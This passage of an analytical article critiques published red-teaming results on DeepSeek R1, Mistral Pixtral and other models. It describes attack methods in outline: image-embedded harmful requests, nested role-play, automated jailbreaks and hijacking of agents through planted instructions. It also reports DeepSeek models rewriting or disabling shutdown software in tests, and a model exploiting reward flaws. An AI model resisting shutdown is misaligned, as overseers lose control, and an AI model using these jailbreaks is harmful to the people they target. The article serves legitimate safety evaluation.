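|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83% | similar | similar | 28% |
| Insecure code | 78% | 62% | 17% | 31% |
| Harmful content | 45% | 18% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| CBRN | 13% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 1.5% | 2.7% | about 0% |

The claim that R1 was "11 times more likely to generate harmful output" than o1 compares a rate of 45% with one of about 4%. The ratio is 2.5 against GPT-4o, which far more people were using. The ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the gap. R1 was 41 percentage points worse than o1 on harmful content but 61 points worse on insecure code, where the ratio was only 4.5. When the better model rarely fails, the ratio becomes very large, and a small change in that model's failure rate changes it a lot.

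The choice of comparison model matters even more for bias. The headline figure was "3x more biased than claude-3-opus", but according to the body of the report, R1's bias was similar to that of GPT-4o and o1. A bank choosing between R1 and one of those OpenAI models would have had no reason to prefer either based on these bias results.

The press release listed five ratios, one for each test. Enkrypt AI compared R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, o1 on insecure code and harmful content, GPT-4o on toxicity, and both o1 and Claude 3 Opus on CBRN. Each comparison was the one that gave the largest available ratio. (Claude 3 Opus produced almost nothing toxic, so there was no usable ratio against it on that test.) Using o1 throughout would have been more informative, since it was R1's obvious rival. Against o1, R1 was about level on bias, 2.5 times worse on toxicity, 3.5 times worse on CBRN, 4.5 times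 worse on insecure code and 11 times worse on harmful content, which is still a bad result.

The leaderboard formula that Enkrypt AI adopted later gives another view of the same numbers. The company did not publish the following calculation, which is only an illustration because the tests may have changed in the meantime:

(83 + 78 + 45 + 13 + 6.68) / 5 = 45.1

5 − 0.08 × 45.1 = 1.4

R1 would have had a risk score of 45.1 and a rating of about 1.4 out of 5. If "similar" bias means 83% for the OpenAI models too, the recovered rates give risk scores of roughly 34 for GPT-4o, 22 for o1 (about half of R1's) and 14 for Claude 3 Opus.

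### Missing numbers

Enkrypt AI didn't report how many prompts it used, who or what judged the answers, or any margins of error. It also didn't say whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service or ran a copy of the weights, a difference that turned out to be very important.

The toxicity test probably used a fairly large number of prompts, because a share that rounds to 6.68% requires at least 374. The test could have been smaller if the figure is an average of several rates. The other four rates are whole percentages and could have come from a few dozen prompts or from thousands.

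The number of prompts determines how precise the headline ratio can be. If each model had received 100 harmful-content prompts, with 45 successes against R1 and 4 against o1, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 4 to 30. With 1,000 prompts each, at the same success rates, it would run from about 8 to 15. R1 is clearly worse in both cases, but only the larger test would justify a figure as exact as 11. These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes by the judge.

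### The press release and the race with China

Agarwal saw the results as a tradeoff for businesses. R1 "offers significant cost advantages in AI deployment", he said in the press release, "but these come with serious risks." His interpretation fits the evidence reasonably well and is consistent with his view that a company can work around a weak model.

The rest of the press release was about geopolitics. It opened with the stock-market losses and the investor Marc Andreessen's description of R1 as "AI's Sputnik moment", which Enkrypt AI took as a sign of national security concerns about the Chinese model. Agarwal said the "AI arms race between the U.S. and China" was intensifying and that the risks needed immediate attention.

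The research could not support a conclusion about Chinese AI. All three comparison models were American and closed, whereas R1 was Chinese and had open weights. R1 was also a reasoning model, unlike two of the three. Testing Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama as well would have helped separate the effects of these differences.

The press release also overstated some findings. It called insecure code "functional hacking tools", although the report describes no attempt to run the code. It placed R1 in the bottom fifth for AI safety, but the report's ranking was for toxicity alone. It also said that R1 had drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorists. The answer printed in the report describes how extremist groups recruit, and its introduction presents this as a way to counter them.

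News outlets repeated most of this unchanged, though Computer Weekly called the evidence preliminary. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* repeated the main ratios but also mentioned that R1's bias was similar to that of the OpenAI models, a similarity the press release had left out.

### Cisco's 100%

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published their own test of R1 on the same Friday. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. Software checked for refusals and people verified the jailbreaks. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 for less than $50 in total.

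Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, failed on 26% of the requests. This makes R1 about 4 times worse, rather than 11 times as in Enkrypt AI's test, even though R1's own failure rate was more than twice as high. Other models failed on 36% to 96% of the requests, according to SecurityWeek, and Futurism reported that the highest rate was for Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model. On this evidence, R1's weakness was not specific to Chinese models.

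Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, might have compromised the model's safety. Reinforcement learning here means rewarding a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, offers some support for this. It found signs that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, and showed that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and other companies' models. But o1 is also a reasoning model and resisted attacks much better, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it this vulnerable. A simpler explanation, and the one the study gives for R1's harmful answers, is that DeepSeek put little effort into safety training.

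### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek published detailed safety results in a later version of its paper on the model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes some safety training, including a reward model built from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. But the last main stage of training used rewards for general behavior, including safety, only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer encouraged the model to exploit flaws in the rewards.

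For the safety test, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. GPT-4o judged the answers as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. They then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates:

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
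|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek's own figure for R1 under attack is nearly twice Enkrypt AI's 45%. It is 2.8 times the figure for GPT-4o, close to Enkrypt AI's ratio of 2.5, and 7 times the figure for o1. Qwen, which is also Chinese and open-weight, did about as well as GPT-4o, so neither nationality nor open weights can explain R1's result.

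The two companies disagree much more about the level of bias. R1's answers to DeepSeek's questions about discrimination were unsafe 19.7% of the time, compared with 83% in Enkrypt AI's test. GPT-4o's rate on DeepSeek's questions was 19.1%, so both companies found R1 and GPT-4o about equally biased. I would trust that comparison more than either company's percentage for R1, neither of which I would rely on. The companies differ on o1, which gave unsafe answers only 7.2% of the time in DeepSeek's test, though it refused over a third of the questions.

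The filter in the last row is a guardrail that DeepSeek runs on its own service. It checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to retract the answer. With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than o1, but it refused 87% of the time. The filter does not come with the downloaded weights, so a company that runs R1 itself faces the 85.9% rate of unsafe answers under attack unless it builds its own filter. Guo and colleagues and Enkrypt AI both recommend building one.

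Guo and colleagues also chose comparisons that favored R1. They rate R1 without its filter as moderately safe and comparable to GPT-4o, which is fair for plain questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks. They write that R1 handles questions about illegal behavior exceptionally well, but without the filter its unsafe rate on them was 28.9%, the highest of any model they tested.

### The US government's evaluation

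CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025. The most secure of the three, an updated R1 called R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Enkrypt AI had not tested for agent hijacking, which matters more when a business's model can take actions.

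The ratio of 94 to 8 is about 12, but it doesn't confirm Enkrypt AI's 11 because CAISI used a later version of R1, different requests and newer American models, including GPT-5. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI also ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's hosted service. Its result for R1 was therefore measured without DeepSeek's filter, and is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek had reported for the original R1 without the filter.

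CAISI doesn't sell guardrails, but it isn't disinterested. The Trump administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". DeepSeek had good reason to want the opposite result, so the fact that the two agree is the strongest evidence that R1 by itself was very easy to jailbreak.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

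Official evaluators have published less about the safety of DeepSeek's newer models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost in May 2026 and placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. In its later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including V4.

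V4 Pro refuses plain harmful requests much more reliably than R1 did. Struppek and colleagues found that it blocked all of the plain requests they tried, but between 98% and 100% of their attacks still succeeded.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the fullest test, and it covers an August update. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, but had no say in the design or findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI found the update substantially safer than the April version. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain on biological risks.

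Concordia AI also tested whether the model would allow a shutdown. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test. Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, got a similar result from V4.1 Flash, a smaller and later model. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly instructed to allow it.

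## The May 2025 report on Mistral's Pixtral models

Pixtral is a family of vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A business might use one to read scanned invoices or answer questions about a chart. Mistral released the smaller model, Pixtral-12B, in September 2024 and Pixtral Large, which has about ten times as many parameters, that November. Amazon began offering an updated version, Pixtral Large 25.02, through its Bedrock service on April 8, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Pixtral Large 25.02* (2025). Enkrypt AI published the results of its attacks on both models a month later.

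### How an image carries a harmful request

A vision-language model converts an image into numbers that it can process alongside the words of the prompt. This lets it read text in images, such as scanned invoices. An attacker can exploit this by putting the harmful part of a request in the image and keeping the typed message innocent. A filter that checks only typed text will miss the harmful part. The model may also be less likely to refuse if its safety training consisted mostly of typed requests.

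Enkrypt AI called this "prompt injection", but "jailbreak" is more accurate because the attacker was the user, not an outsider who had planted hidden instructions. The difference matters to a business because a jailbreak needs a malicious user, whereas an innocent employee could trigger an injection by uploading a doctored document.

### The 700 prompts

Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) used 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) and 200 about CBRN weapons. The CSEM prompts included requests for help with grooming and blackmail and for sexual descriptions of minors. Enkrypt AI turned each prompt into an image paired with typed text. It tested Pixtral Large through Bedrock and Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own platform, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models produced only text, so the results don't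 cover the generation of abusive images.

People reviewed the answers, but Enkrypt AI didn't report how many reviewers there were or how often they disagreed. For CSEM, they looked for "implicit compliance, suggestive language, or failure to disengage". This broad standard makes sense for child safety, since a chatbot should end such a conversation. But it means an answer counted as unsafe could be anything from usable advice for an offender to a clumsy warning that stayed on the subject too long. Enkrypt AI rightly blacked out most of the sample answers, so outsiders can't tell which kind was more common.

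Even so, a reader can check much more here than in the DeepSeek report.

### The rates and the ratios

On average, 68% of the prompts drew harmful content from the Pixtral models. For CBRN the rate was 90%. If the 68% covers all 700 prompts, the two figures imply this rate for CSEM:

(0.68 × 700 − 0.90 × 200) / 500 = 0.59

If the 68% is instead a plain average of the two categories, the CSEM rate was 46%. Either rate is terrible for a model that the public might use.

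The headline claim, however, was that the models were 60 times more prone to produce CSEM than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model can fail on more than 100% of the prompts, so a factor of 60 means that the comparison models failed on at most 1.7%, or about eight prompts in 500. If Pixtral's rate was 59%, they failed on about five. If the reviewers had judged three more of a comparison model's answers unsafe, the ratio would have fallen from about 60 to 37. With three fewer, it would have risen to almost 150. A change of three answers in Pixtral's own results would have moved its rate by less than one percentage point.

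Chance also makes the ratio uncertain. With 296 failures against five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 25 to 140, while the interval for Pixtral's failure rate is only about four percentage points either way. Pixtral was clearly far worse than its rivals on this test, but "60 times" is much too precise. The absolute rate is more reliable and more useful, since a business deciding whether to put Pixtral in front of customers needs to know how often it fails.

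The CBRN ratio is even less clear. Enkrypt AI's summary gives a factor of 40 for the two Pixtral models, but the results section gives 18 for Pixtral Large. Enkrypt AI's press release, *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads* (2025), gives "40X" in one paragraph and "18-40 times" in another. At a Pixtral failure rate of 90%, a comparison model would have failed on ten of the 200 prompts if the factor is 18, and on four or five if it is 40.

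The two ratios cannot be explained by Pixtral Large being 18 times worse and Pixtral-12B 40 times worse if both use the same comparison model and the 90% is an average for the two Pixtral models. Pixtral-12B would have failed more than twice as often as Pixtral Large, so Pixtral Large's rate could not have exceeded 45%, and the average could not have exceeded 72.5%. Enkrypt AI may have used different comparison models for the two figures, or one of them may be a mistake. The 18 appears next to a description of the test as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, which matches the DeepSeek report but not the 200 prompts described a few pages earlier, so Enkrypt AI probably reused some old text.

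### Whether the images made the difference

In its press release, Enkrypt AI attributed the failures to instructions inside image files rather than to malicious text. To show this, it would have needed to compare the results with those from the same requests typed without images, but it reported no such test.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a later Enkrypt study that Agarwal co-wrote, found that another Mistral model, Mistral Small, gave unsafe answers to at least 89% of CBRN requests typed in plain words. If the Pixtral models were similar, an attacker had little need for images. Image attacks would still matter to a company that relies on a text filter, because the filter would block a typed request but miss the same request in an image.

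Harshangi (2025) wrote in *Multimodal AI at Risk* that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral" and reflect wider problems with models that process images. Enkrypt AI's comparison seems more encouraging, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also process images and resisted nearly all of the same attacks. Other attacks might have worked on those models, but Mistral could evidently have done much better against the attacks tested.

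### Replies from Mistral, Thorn and Amazon

Mistral told Euronews that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. It also said it was partnering on red-teaming for this kind of material with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. But Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that Thorn said it was not working with Mistral on any red-teaming at the time, although the two were in discussions.

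Mistral's statement was based on a real relationship. Mistral AI had joined Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, in committing to child-safety principles for generative AI, and had agreed to publish reports on its progress. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) includes Mistral's first such report, as well as reports from Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. All four companies whose models or services Enkrypt AI used had therefore made child-safety commitments, yet the results differed enormously. Evidently, a buyer can't predict much about how a particular model will behave from the fact that its developer signed the principles.

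Amazon's response was vaguer. IT Edge News' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack* paraphrased it in one line, saying that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, emphasizes collaboration on safety measures to protect users. The paraphrase doesn't address whether the findings were right or whether Amazon would change anything.

### Retirement of the models

Mistral has since retired both models from its own platform. Mistral AI's *Pixtral 12B* gives a deprecation date of December 2, 2025 and recommends Ministral 3 14B. Mistral AI's *Pixtral Large* gives February 27, 2026 for the original version of the larger model and recommends Mistral Medium 3.5. Neither page gives a reason. Each model was about 15 months old by then, and AI companies routinely replace models of that age, so the dates are weak evidence that Enkrypt AI's report had any effect.

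The version that Enkrypt AI attacked stayed available longer on Amazon's service. In August 2026, 15 months after the report, AWS's page *Pixtral Large* still listed version 25.02 as active. People who downloaded the weights can also keep using them.

Mistral later released a tool for the underlying problem, an open-weight guardrail model called Shieldstral that checks both text and images. According to Mistral, a company writes its policy as a yes-or-no question and receives a score for each piece of content, and it doesn't have to retrain the guardrail when the policy changes.

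### Agarwal on liability and child protection

In the press release that Enkrypt AI (2025) posted on its website, Agarwal called the research "a wake-up call" with implications for "enterprise liability, public safety, and child protection." He added that "these are not theoretical risks" and that vulnerable people in particular could suffer significant harm. Euronews quoted a version of the first statement with national security in place of enterprise liability.

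Agarwal didn't give a legal argument for the liability. The worry is most convincing for a company that lets the public upload images to a chatbot, since any stranger could extract grooming advice from a product with the company's name on it. A firm that uses Pixtral to read its own invoices is much less exposed, because one of its employees would have to attack the model. The point about child protection holds even if no company is liable, because an offender who gets help from a chatbot is still dangerous.

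Enkrypt AI recommended five measures:

- Train the model further on red-teaming data, so that it learns to prefer safe answers to harmful ones.
- Keep attacking the model and the products built on it with automated tests.
- Install guardrails that take account of context and check images as well as text.
- Log requests and answers, and prepare a response to incidents.
- Publish a "model risk card" that tells customers about known weaknesses.

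These are sensible, though hardly specific to Pixtral. The checklist also mentions bias in consumer banking, which the test didn't measure. The further training requires access to the weights, so a company that rents Pixtral Large from Amazon must rely on the other four. A developer that does train on the red-teaming prompts will also need new ones for the next test, because a model could learn to refuse those 700 particular requests without becoming safe.

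### The CBRN study of ten models

Kumar and colleagues extended the CBRN work to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral in the second quarter of 2025. They wrote 200 text-only prompts, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added 180 from FORTRESS, a public benchmark. They gave every model each prompt as a plain request, in a disguised form such as a code, and inside a nested role-play in which characters invent further characters. Two people rated each answer and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

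The role-play was devastating for most models:

| Model | Plain request | Nested role-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 27% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 17% | 86% |
| Median of all ten | 33.8% | 86.0% |

Attacks on Mistral Small succeeded 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of attack, so disguising the request made little difference. The range for Claude Opus 4 was 2% to 28%. Kumar and colleagues highlight a range of "2% to 96%", which compares Claude's best result with Mistral's worst. The overall rates, 13% for Claude and 94% for Mistral, are a fairer comparison and still very far apart.

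These figures also show that the ratio between two companies' models can depend on the method of attack. Mistral Small failed more than three times as often as GPT-4.1 on plain requests, but at most 1.14 times as often under role-play, because GPT-4.1's failure rate had risen almost to Mistral Small's. The factor of 18 to 40 in the Pixtral report also applies to only one method of attack, and Enkrypt AI might have found a far smaller gap with another.

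Some of the study's numbers changed between publications. Enkrypt AI's *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, a page for an earlier version, gives a range of 18.9% to 84.3%. But CIO Influence's *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study* lists Claude Opus 4 at 14.3%, below that range. The highest score there belonged to a different Mistral model, Magistral Medium. Both pages present 92.9% as the worst case for requests to enhance a dangerous material, whereas the paper gives it as the success rate for such requests in general. Both versions have the same broad ranking, with Anthropic's models well ahead and Mistral's last.

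Commenting on the earlier version, Agarwal said that CBRN vulnerabilities "are no longer theoretical" and that the industry needs "transparency, collaboration, and rigorous testing". The paper partly meets this standard. Kumar and colleagues shared their findings with the affected developers before publication but withheld the full set of prompts to prevent misuse. That was reasonable, although it prevents others from repeating the test exactly.

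### From an unsafe answer to a weapon

Kumar and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful content from the prompt. They also didn't measure whether any instructions in the answer would work, so an unsafe answer in this study is not necessarily a useful one. They acknowledge earlier research by OpenAI and Anthropic in which models gave at most marginal help with biological weapons, because making one takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

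To find out whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed, researchers must compare people who use it with people who have only public tools such as search engines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a standard way to run such comparisons, since existing studies differ in their baselines, their scoring and even their definition of a non-expert. Enkrypt AI's rates measure an earlier step, which is how often a model's refusals fail. Those failures matter more when a model can provide more information, and newer models can provide more. Anthropic added special CBRN protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

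Those protections may have contributed to Claude Opus 4's low rate. They probably don't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 4, a less advanced model that Anthropic released without them, had a rate that was not much higher, at 19.7%, in the earlier version of the study.

Later evidence suggests that the strongest models have become much harder to jailbreak. No attack worked reliably against GPT-5.6 Sol on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which looks like a large improvement on GPT-4.1, though the tests and the thresholds for success were different. However, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly there, and FAR.AI's comparison of flagship models didn't include Mistral. A business that moves from Pixtral Large to Mistral Medium 3.5 should therefore test the new model directly, with harmful requests in images as well as in typed text.
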